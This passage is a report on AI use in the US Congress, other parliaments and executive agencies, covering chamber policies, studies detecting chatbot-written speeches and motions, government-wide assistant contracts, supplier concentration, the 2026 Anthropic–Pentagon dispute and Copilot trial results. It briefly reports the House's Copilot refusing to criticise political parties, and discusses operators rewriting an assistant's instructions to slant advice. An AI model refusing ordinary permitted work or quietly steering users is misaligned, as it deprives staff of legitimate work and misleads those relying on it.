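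In September 2024 the House adopted its first chamber-wide AI policy. The chief administrative officer reviews each tool for particular uses and the Committee on House Administration approves it, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024). The House has not published the policy, but The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* relays an account from POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures modernise and has read the text. Staff may generally use AI for internal work that doesn't involve sensitive information or major decisions. They need a manager's approval to generate letters to constituents or talking points for a member. The policy forbids deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) and the use of constituents' personal information in casework.

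The House brought Copilot back a year later. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would offer up to 6,000 licences for a version that can connect to a user's email and stored files, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). By August 2026, staff were using about half of the licences, and House guidance also allowed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The guidance barred staff from using AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation.

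The House's Copilot also refuses political requests. One staffer showed The Washington Post a reply in which it declined to criticise parties, politicians or political groups. This may protect the institution from embarrassment, but partisan argument is a large part of what congressional offices produce, and staff who need it can open another chatbot. The refusals also show that a single setting can determine what thousands of legislative staff get from an assistant. A setting that made the assistant emphasise some arguments over others would be much harder for users to notice than a refusal, and it matters more to the concentrated-channel argument.

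The Senate took a similar route. In 2023 it allowed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat for research and evaluation only, with non-sensitive data. In October 2025 a framework created separate approval tiers for tools that handle non-sensitive data and tools that handle official Senate data. In March 2026 the Senate's chief information officer cleared Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official data, the first tools to reach that tier, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

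404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* contains the full text of the Senate memo. The memo describes Copilot as suitable for drafting, summarising, research, talking points and briefing material, which covers most of what a legislative aide writes. Every Senate employee gets free access to Copilot Chat and a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. Copilot Chat cannot search Senate email or shared folders by itself, so it works only with what a user gives it. The memo does not list forbidden uses and refers staff to the Senate's AI policy, which is not public. POPVOX Foundation reports that this policy advises staff not to enter personally identifiable information or details of physical security. The Senate has not approved Claude. A discussion published by the think tank AEI describes confusion among staff about which tools each chamber permits.

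In theory, the House can suspend or dismiss staff who break its rules. Nobody The Washington Post asked could name a case in either chamber, and most of the staffers it interviewed said they didn't know the rules. A former senior Republican aide whose office subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude called the situation "a free-for-all".

### What chatbot phrasing can show

In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Conservative MP Luke Evans gave the British Parliament's first chatbot-written speech, reading out a passage that included a line attributed to Winston Churchill. Hansard's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022) records that when a Labour member asked whether Evans or artificial intelligence had written it, Evans confirmed that ChatGPT had.

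By 2025, many people suspected that MPs were using chatbots to write their speeches. Tom Tugendhat, a former Conservative minister, complained in the Commons about "ChatGPT generated press releases" from the Labour benches, according to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*. He cited an analysis by Pimlico Journal, a British online magazine, which had searched Commons speeches from 2007 to 2025 for words that chatbots favour. TechRound reports that "underscores", "streamline" and "navigating" became much more common after ChatGPT's launch. DESIblitz (2025) reports that the analysis also found more sentences of the form "not just X, but Y".

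The phrase "I rise to speak" attracted the most attention. PoliticsHome did its own count for both Houses and found 601 uses in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same part of 2024 and 227 in 2023. The comparison with 2024 exaggerates the rise, because Parliament lost several weeks that year to the general election. The phrase was about 2.6 times as common as in 2023.

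Chatbots probably caused some of this, but there are other possible causes. The election brought in many new MPs, who may prefer formal openings or copy them from one another. The Hansard Society has also shown that speeches have become shorter and more numerous over the past 15 years or so, which means more openings. That trend is too gradual to explain a sudden jump, but it makes raw counts over many years misleading.

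Even if chatbots caused the whole increase since 2023, about 227 of the 601 uses of the phrase (38%) would have occurred without them. An MP's use of the phrase therefore does not prove that the MP used a chatbot.

A more careful method combines many weak clues. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, started with British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before 2022, when it was very unlikely that anyone was using a chatbot to write them. They had a model summarise 1,400 texts in each language and then had models write full texts from the summaries. This gave them human and machine versions with much the same content. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell the two versions apart. Theirs is linear, which means that it adds up evidence in roughly this way:

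score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures how much of a given wording feature the text contains, and each w is a weight that the program learns from the examples. The weight is positive for features more typical of the machine versions and negative for those more typical of the human versions. The constant b is the starting score, and the program labels a text as machine-written if its total score passes a threshold. A reader can see which features raised the score, which is impossible with many commercial detectors.

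Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* examines AI use in motions, the proposals that members of the Swedish parliament submit. The share written with AI assistance rose from 0.1% in 2022–23 to 6.5% in 2025–26, and the share with at least one AI-assisted paragraph rose from 1.7% to 9.4%, or about 300 motions in the latest session. None of those motions disclosed the AI use. The researchers found no significant difference between parties. When they checked their detection method on texts from 2021, where any detection had to be a mistake, they found only one error.

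The British half of the study is better evidence about government departments than about backbench MPs. Suvanto and colleagues collected written statements from Hansard, the official record. Ministers use these statements to announce government business, and civil servants normally draft them. Press coverage, including Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026), reports that AI use has quadrupled in four years but mistakenly describes the British texts as motions.

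This method is also more reliable for measuring a trend than for judging a single text. If a detector wrongly flags a small, steady share of human texts, researchers can measure that share on old texts and subtract it from the total, but they can't tell which of the flagged texts are mistakes. Detectors also do worse on short texts, and some work suggests that they are biased against people writing in a second language. Nor can the check on texts from 2021 rule out that people who have since read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it.

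A more basic limitation in studying influence is that detectors measure only wording. They may miss a legislator who takes an entire argument from a chatbot and rewrites it, but flag one who works out the argument alone and has a chatbot polish the grammar.

In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of all bills from two Congresses through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It classed about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, but 26% of "extensions of remarks", the part of the record where members submit congratulations and commentary that they don't deliver aloud. If this is right, members use chatbots mostly for their least important texts.

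Decker then had Claude rate the ideology of each text. Within both parties, AI-written texts were more socially progressive, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. The effect was smaller among bills, where it seemed to come from resolutions rather than substantive legislation. Decker suspects that the difference reflects the models' style and staff's choices about which texts to write with AI, and he concludes that AI has not influenced legislation. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Ratings on five broad scales would miss an altered clause or an unusual choice of witness, and Claude's ratings may be biased. Decker published the analysis himself as a first pass, and has already withdrawn one result after finding a mistake.

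### Chatbot text in the official record

AI use can sometimes be identified without a detector. In the summer of 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary. The summary's first line included a time and the words "Claude responded:", because an aide had pasted in the chatbot's answer without cleaning it up. Luna replied that most staff use such tools and that there was nothing illegal about it. The Washington Post confirms that it broke no House rule.

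Her defence is partly fair, since aides have always written these summaries and nobody has shown that this one misdescribed the amendment. But whoever pasted it had not read its first line closely, and many colleagues would know the amendment only from the summary, because members had filed hundreds of amendments to the bill and few can have read them all in full.

Bill Oliver, a Conservative member of the provincial assembly in New Brunswick, Canada, gave a speech of about 34 minutes on 9 June 2026 that contained two passages apparently left over from a chatbot's draft, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607*. One of them, quoted in Daily Hive's *'Get this fossil out'* (2026), introduced "a more natural, flowing version of that section". The passages suggest that Oliver or an aide had asked for a rewrite, so the ideas may well have been their own. They also suggest that he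 had not read the speech carefully before giving it.

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and it became law. Rosário revealed only after the vote that ChatGPT had written it. The idea was his, and his colleagues could read every word before voting, but they had no reason to check the text for hallucinations because they didn't know a chatbot had written it.

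### Who checks the work

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, published the main international guidelines in 2024, under which parliaments should label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. Rosário's colleagues received no such disclosure. A shorter version of the guidelines for members includes, as an essential principle, communicating clearly about when and how they use AI. Suvanto and colleagues, who quote both versions, point out that such guidance is usually not binding.

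The House's own principles are similar but vaguer. The Committee on House Administration asks for human oversight of significant decisions, clear policies, testing before deployment, staff training and transparency. On disclosure, it asks only for "considerations" for revealing AI's part in legislative drafting. In a footnote to the principles, the committee discloses that it used an AI tool to make the document clearer.

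In practice, each member decides how their staff may use AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan lets her staff use it to speed up their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. They must take training, and her office runs unannounced spot checks. Other offices have no written policy, and staff in strict offices can feel at a disadvantage. A Republican press secretary whose office limits AI complained to The Washington Post that "we could churn out so many op-eds" with looser rules.

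Legislators' offices differ from ministries mainly in that individual aides may decide how to use AI, whereas a ministry has departmental rules and a long briefing chain. Sydney Broome, 22, is the only press secretary in her congressman's office. She uses Claude to find reporters' contact details but doesn't let it write anything in her boss's name. She made that rule herself, and a less careful aide could make a different one.

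Opponents in a legislature read each other's work and enjoy finding mistakes in it, a check that ministries mostly lack. A member's error also matters less than a minister's, because the member has only one vote among many. Both protections weaken if the same assistants serve everyone. Opponents then become less useful critics, as Jones's rival departments would, and a mistake that reaches a hundred offices can affect many votes at once.

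Legislators without any staff are the least protected from AI's mistakes. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time aides, uses AI to research policy, handle constituents' email, and write speeches and legislation. If she misses a mistake, no aide will catch it before the text reaches the chamber.

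## Government-wide assistants and the companies that supply them

A government-wide assistant is one that a government provides to many of its staff under its own contract and security terms. Congressional offices can mostly pick their own chatbots, but in the executive branch one contract may determine which assistant hundreds of thousands of people use at work. Few of those people are senior, but they gather the facts and write the drafts that senior officials read. The contracts may therefore affect more decisions than the few leaders' own use of ChatGPT does.

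### The main deployments

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the US federal government, made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within about two weeks. GSA (2025) announced that ChatGPT would cost $1 per agency, and GSA listed Gemini at $0.47 per agency. GSA said the agreement for Claude, which cost $1 per user, was also open to Congress and the courts if they approved.

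In the same month, GSA opened USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several developers. Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the developers at launch, and reports that GSA had considered up to six others, including Mistral and xAI. Officials described GSA as a "curator of sorts", according to GovCIO's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*.

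GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform, has the most reported users. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini. Within two months, five of the six military branches had made it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. On 31 August 2026, the department added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that staff may use both with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

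The cheap GSA agreements were due to end in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced theirs with discounts on metered use, where agencies pay for the amount of text the models process. GSA announced 50% off ChatGPT for 27 months from October, and FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports 40% off Claude.

| Deployment | Developers of the models | Who runs it | Terms and reported use |
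|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT through GSA, August 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, also sold through resellers and cloud marketplaces | $1 per agency, then half price for metered use; over 1 million users, including state and local government |
| Claude through GSA, August 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic, also sold through resellers and cloud companies | $1 per user, then 40% off metered use; about 500 federal, state and local bodies |
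| Gemini through GSA, August 2025 | Google | Google | $0.47 per agency, in an offer due to end on 15 November 2026 |
| USAi, August 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at launch | GSA, in a secure cloud | Free until September 2026, then a platform fee plus the cost of use |
| GenAI.mil, December 2025 | Google; also OpenAI and xAI from 31 August 2026 | Defense Department | 1.7 million people had used it by the end of August 2026, out of more than 3 million staff |
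| StateChat | Anthropic until March 2026, then OpenAI | State Department | In-house chatbot for the department's staff |

Several other governments have built their own assistants using models from outside developers. Singapore's is called Pair, Japan's Gennai and the European Commission's GPT@EC. Britain's Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, is part of a set of tools called Humphrey. Australia started by testing a finished product, Microsoft's Copilot, and France built an assistant called Albert on openly released models.

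### Access and use

Governments and suppliers often announce how many people have access to an assistant, which can be far more than the number who use it, as with the House's half-used Copilot licences. GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. OpenAI claims more than 1 million users but includes state and local governments in the total, and Google and Anthropic gave no figures when asked, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Anthropic later said that weekly users of its government product had grown about eightfold since February 2026. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that nobody has independently verified this. Without a starting number, the increase could be from 1,000 users to 8,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000.

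The Pentagon's usage figures for GenAI.mil are hard to reconcile. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, as saying in June 2026 that 1.5 million of 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 in December. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that three weeks earlier the department had counted 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user over a little more than five months, or roughly two a week, though the typical rate may have been higher because some users had joined only recently. But 1.5 million daily users would produce 57 million prompts in 38 days even if each entered only one a day. Michael's figure is more plausible as a count of people who had used the platform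 at least once.

In September, the department's chief digital and AI officer put weekly use at about 2 million people. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports the figure as more than 2 million, while MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports "up to 2 million people a week". The department had counted 1.7 million users in total at the end of August. Either several hundred thousand people joined in about three weeks, which the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok makes possible, or the two figures measure different things.

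These totals don't measure how much of the platform's output reaches a decision-maker, but Michael gave an example of how it can. Staff who must report to Congress every year can upload the relevant papers and have an assistant draft the report in what he estimates is five hours instead of 200. If staff do this routinely, members of Congress will be reading a model's selection from the Pentagon's papers. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, says it also moved GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching its own policies, onto GenAI.mil in June. Staff now use the same platform to find the rules and to draft papers that apply them.

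### Why the supplier and the model need separate counts

The supplier that sells or hosts an assistant is often a different company from the developer that trained its model. Microsoft, for example, sells Copilot but also offers Anthropic's models through its office software, Microsoft 365. In March 2026, Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Claude could stay available there to every customer except the Pentagon, according to *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label* (Gold, 2026). A civil servant using a Microsoft product may therefore be reading an answer from Anthropic's model. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon attributes Grok for Government to a supplier called Starshield AI, although xAI developed Grok.

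In March 2026 the State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in its chatbot, StateChat (Nextgov/FCW, *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, 2026). A count of products would not show this change, because diplomats kept using StateChat under the same name even though a different company's training now shaped every answer.

The number of suppliers and the number of developers matter for different risks. Whoever runs the product can change its price, withdraw it, log what users type and usually add standing instructions. The developer determines what the model learns in training, including any slant or blind spot. If five suppliers sell assistants built on the same model, switching between them won't remove an error in that model.

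Who controls the system prompt, the assistant's standing instructions, usually depends on how the government buys the model. The supplier of a finished assistant normally writes at least part of the prompt, while a department that builds its own chatbot around a rented model can normally write the prompt itself. Outsiders rarely see it in either case. When GSA announced the new ChatGPT agreement, it gave details of prices, ordering and training but did not say who sets the system prompt.

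### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in it:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose three companies supply all the assistants in a government, with 60%, 25% and 15% of use. The index is 60² + 25² + 15² = 3,600 + 625 + 225 = 4,450. A single supplier would give 10,000, and a hundred equal suppliers would give 100. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the company with 60% of use contributes about 80% of the total. The American competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

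A government's index for suppliers can be very different from its index for models. If the three suppliers in the example all use one developer's model, the index is 4,450 for suppliers and 10,000 for models. If a single government platform offers three developers' models and staff use them equally, the index is 10,000 for suppliers and about 3,333 for models.

Almost none of the real shares are public. The clearest exception is GenAI.mil before 31 August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the platform had only Gemini until then, so its index for models was 10,000. The department has not published how use has since divided between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. But with three developers the index cannot be lower than 3,333, the value for equal shares, which is still well above the level that American authorities call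 highly concentrated.

OpenAI's figure of 1 million users isn't enough to calculate its share of users in the federal civilian agencies, because it includes other levels of government and there is no comparable figure for Google or Anthropic. Many employees probably also use more than one assistant, so each company's share of prompts would be a better measure than its share of users. Its share of the drafts that reach ministers would be better still.

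The second condition of the concentrated-channel argument, that a few systems serve most officials, therefore looks well supported for the US government, though nobody can measure it precisely. A government-wide index could also miss the concentration that matters most. If a ministry's staff use many different assistants but every private office uses Copilot, the average will show little concentration even though the minister's papers all pass through one product.

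### The Anthropic dispute as a test

In 2026 a dispute with Anthropic showed how easily the US government could change AI suppliers. It began in negotiations to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* sets out the history.

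On 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that all federal agencies were to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to businesses linked to foreign adversaries. He gave his department up to six months to switch to alternatives. Mondaq notes that the government had not issued formal instructions to all agencies to carry out the president's announcement.

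By 3 March the State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) were all dropping Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). HHS told its staff to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 engineers had been using Anthropic's products for programming and that their move to alternatives "has proceeded easily". The spokesman had a reason to play down any disruption, but programmers can check a new model's code by running it, while policy analysts have no equally quick way to check a briefing note.

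The State Department also replaced Claude quickly, giving staff until 6 March, a week after Trump's post, to move the custom assistants they had built on it. Defense One (2026) reports that the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. Data from before then cannot include the result of that year's American presidential election. Supplying the model with newer documents can fill such gaps, but diplomats used to the earlier StateChat might not have realised how much recent information the new version lacked.

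FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* describes a legal declaration in which an Anthropic executive said that, by late March, six agencies had ended contracts with the company or stopped using its technology, and ten more had contracts or used it through other companies. The same article reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked both the ban on Anthropic and its designation as a supply-chain risk because they appeared "designed to punish Anthropic". HHS staff then got Claude back with their old conversations intact, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*.

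The Federal Communications Commission took longer to return to Claude. It cancelled a pilot on 11 March, less than three weeks after starting it, and signed a new $1 contract in July. Poulson reports this in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, a self-published article that draws on a public contract summary.

The Pentagon took much longer to leave. Claude had been the first AI system on its classified network. Eight months after the designation, a spokesperson told MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, so its exit appears to have overrun the six months Hegseth allowed. Lin's March order had also barred the department from enforcing the designation, so technical difficulty can't explain the whole delay. Poulson cites a Financial Times report that in June the National Security Agency, which is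 part of the department, was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks. If that is right, the department was adopting one Anthropic product while removing another, perhaps because it had nothing as good for that job.

The courts have not settled the dispute. On 27 August, Lin ruled against the government's broader restrictions, calling its actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that this ruling covers Defense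 Department work and does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Meanwhile, GSA had signed its expanded agreement with Anthropic, so one part of the government was offering agencies a discount on a product that another part had banned as a security risk.

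The civilian agencies could stop using Claude within days largely because they already had alternatives. GSA had made cheap agreements with OpenAI and Google six months earlier, and HHS could direct staff to those companies' assistants. An agency that had approved only Claude would have had to either break the president's order or take the tool away. The episode therefore supports buying from several suppliers, though it is weaker evidence about a government that has spent ten years building its work around one.

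Removing a supplier also makes the market more concentrated. If the company with 25% in the invented example has to leave and its users divide between the other two in proportion to their size, the shares become 80% and 20%, and the index rises from 4,450 to 6,800.

The speed of the change is reassuring for an agency that wants to leave a bad supplier, but it also shows how much a single order can change. Within about a week of a social media post, State Department staff were getting answers from a different model, and nobody had first shown that it gave better advice. A government with a worse motive could use the same power to move its staff to a model it found more agreeable.

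### One platform or several suppliers

Supporters of central buying argue first that it saves money. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's buying service, argues that agencies lose bargaining power and end up with different terms when each negotiates alone. She puts the savings from GSA's central agreements, which cover AI and other technology, at $1.6 billion. Patrick Newbold, the chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, asked whether anyone would rather have 50 agencies negotiate for similar services, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

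Security checks are another reason, because agencies can spend months approving a system before staff may use it, and by then a newer model may have replaced it. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, GSA's Ryan Palmer says that USAi does this "boring work" once for everyone, and that he is standardising telemetry, the automatic records of how a system runs.

USAi also lets agencies rerun tests of a model, such as how well it does a particular job or how readily it discloses information it shouldn't, which can reveal whether its performance has changed since they approved it. But FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions* reports that GSA has given no general advice on how often to rerun them. USAi also now has a price. MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* dates the new charge to 1 September 2026, and an agency under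 pressure to save money could decide to do without the platform and its tests.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, makes the best-developed case against GSA's approach. She argues that the near-zero prices hid the real costs, which come once staff have built their work around a tool. Nothing technical stops them from switching to another tool, but people dislike doing so. She said she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her own projects. Before the agreements expired, she warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal".

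The renewals only partly support her view. Agencies that paid a dollar now pay for every use, and analysts at Gartner warn that such bills are hard to predict because suppliers don't clearly explain how they calculate them. But the new terms still offer large discounts and require no minimum purchase, which suggests that suppliers were competing for the business and that GSA kept some bargaining power. The administration's dispute with Anthropic also showed that civilian agencies could quickly overcome their staff's habits when ordered to.

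Staff who lose an official assistant because it costs too much may go back to personal accounts, where their department has no security terms and no log. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

A government can have both a central platform and several suppliers. USAi and GenAI.mil put several developers' models behind one login, which keeps the common security checks and makes it easier to drop a model. The Pentagon overstated the effect when it said that adding Grok was "eliminating vendor lock", because Gemini had a head start of more than eight months and, if Tillipman is right about habits, many users will stay with it. The platform's operator also gains power, because whoever chooses the default model and writes the standing instructions on GenAI.mil could affect more people there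 than any one of the three developers.

A government can go further and run an openly released model on its own computers. The developer then can't withdraw the model, raise its price or quietly replace it, and the government controls the system prompt. The drawbacks are the cost of machines and specialist staff, and the risk of falling behind the best commercial models. Any slant from the original training also remains unless the government retrains the model.

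Another problem with public control is that it gives the government of the day the power that the appeals court feared Anthropic having. A minister who disliked the civil service's advice could have the assistant's instructions rewritten, and officials might be no more likely to notice than if a company had done it. Someone outside the chain of command, such as an auditor or a parliamentary committee, would therefore need to be able to inspect a publicly run assistant's instructions and changes of model.

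Tillipman's more modest remedy is for agencies to secure good terms early and build the capacity to leave a supplier. For an assistant, that would mean keeping a second one approved and in regular use, and storing the staff's custom instructions in a form that another model can read. It would also mean testing both assistants on the department's real work before anyone has to switch, since the State Department had about a week to do so.

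## What trials of Copilot and ChatGPT in government measured

Several governments have tested assistants on their own staff. In the largest of the trials described here, 20,000 people in 12 British public bodies had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid version of Copilot that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The main result in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) was an average saving of 26 minutes a day. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the trial showed significant productivity gains from AI tools, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*.

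Two of the 12 bodies also published their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade published *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), and the Department for Work and Pensions published *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) covers an earlier trial across the Australian government. The Australian Treasury started late because of the national budget and reported separately in *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025).

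| Evaluation | Dates of trial | Who had licences | Main evidence | Comparison with non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 30 September to 31 December 2024 | 20,000 staff in 12 bodies | 7,115 survey replies, usage records for 14,500 people, five focus groups | None |
| Department for Business and Trade | October to December 2024 | 1,000 staff, about 70% volunteers and 30% chosen at random | 300 one-week diaries, 13 interviews, timed tasks | Six colleagues interviewed, five in timed tasks |
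| Department for Work and Pensions | October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 head-office staff, a mix of volunteers and colleagues' nominees | 1,716 survey replies, 19 interviews | 2,535 non-users surveyed |
| Digital Transformation Agency | January to June 2024 | About 5,765 volunteers in 56 agencies | 831 replies to the final survey, interviews, focus groups | None |
| Australian Treasury | 20 May to 23 August 2024 | 218 volunteers | 136 replies to the final survey, 49 from managers, focus groups | None |

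All five evaluations cover Copilot as it was in 2024 or early 2025. Developers have since replaced the models, so the results may not apply to newer versions. They also may not apply to ChatGPT, which Pennsylvania has piloted with state employees. Staff at the Australian Treasury thought Copilot performed worse than AI products they had used elsewhere, partly because of the Treasury's security restrictions.

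### Minutes saved

The figure of 26 minutes comes from users' own estimates. Towards the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked them how much time Copilot saved on an average day, with answers in bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the answers. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

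Saving 26 minutes a day over 220 working days adds up to about 95 hours. That is about 13 working days of 7.4 hours, which matches the service's own estimate. But some users may have forgotten to subtract the time they spent checking what Copilot wrote. If checking used up half the saving, about 6.5 days would remain.

Respondents also used Copilot more than other licence holders did. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If every active user saved as much time as the respondents and everyone else saved none, the average saving would fall to about 21 minutes. In the extreme case that only the respondents saved time, it would be about nine minutes.

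Microsoft's usage records at the Department for Business and Trade are another reason for caution. Licence holders there averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or just over one a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to produce the cross-government figure. Using Copilot to summarise a long meeting might save that much time, but using it to tidy an email probably wouldn't.

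The same department tried to get better estimates by asking licence holders to keep a diary for a week. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without. The department then counted the time spent as a loss if someone had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available. The cross-government figure doesn't include either correction. Together they cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. Drafting reports and briefings still saved the most time, at 1.3 hours per task.

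The diaries still depend on a guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken. The Department for Work and Pensions reduced this problem by surveying people who didn't have Copilot. It compared how long users and non-users said they spent each day on eight routine tasks, with a regression, a calculation that tries to separate Copilot's effect from other differences between the groups. In simplified form:

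time on tasks = a + b × C + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ + e

C is 1 for someone with Copilot and 0 for someone without, and the x's are characteristics of the person, such as grade, age or type of job. The term e covers everything the survey did not measure. The number of interest, b, is the difference associated with having Copilot after allowing for the x's.

Before any adjustment, Copilot users spent 10 minutes less on the tasks. Adjusting for grade, gender, age, job and health raised the difference to 11 or 12 minutes. When the department also adjusted for interest in AI, the estimate rose to 19 minutes, which it published as its main result. The department suggests that AI enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they like refining an email or searching a bit further, so a simple comparison would understate the time Copilot saves them.

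That may be right, but the jump depends on a weak measurement. The department asked people how interested they had been in Copilot only after months of use, and those who came to like it may remember being keener than they were. Users and non-users also differed so much in interest that the calculation had relatively few similar people to compare. A range of 10 to 19 minutes is fairer than 19 alone.

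The 19 minutes is the average of eight separate estimates, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching for information, so it can't be compared with the daily total of 26 minutes. Someone who did all eight tasks every day and saved the estimated time on each would save 155 minutes a day. Yet only 30% of users told the department that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. People probably can't divide their day into eight tasks accurately.

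The British results differ partly because they measure different things. The 26 minutes is an estimate for a whole day, the 1.3 hours is for one document, and the 19 minutes is an average across tasks. None comes from an experiment that gave Copilot to randomly chosen staff and timed their normal work.

Australian users estimated that they saved up to an hour on summarising, writing first drafts and searching for information, although up to 7% said Copilot added time to some activities. According to Information Age, the trial cost more than A$1.2 million and was open to over 7,600 staff, more than the number of licences in the official evaluation. The Australian Treasury did not measure savings on basic tasks, but calculated that a mid-level employee would need to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of a licence. An assistant could therefore easily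 pay for itself without making much difference to the department's work.

Copilot disappointed many of the volunteers in the Australian Treasury's trial. TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government* reports that, before the trial, 75% expected it to help with some of their work and 6% expected it to be of little or no use. After the trial, 59% said it had been of little or no use. The Treasury thinks its survey results were probably too favourable, because people who disliked Copilot tended to drop out and may have ignored the questionnaires.

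### Quality by task

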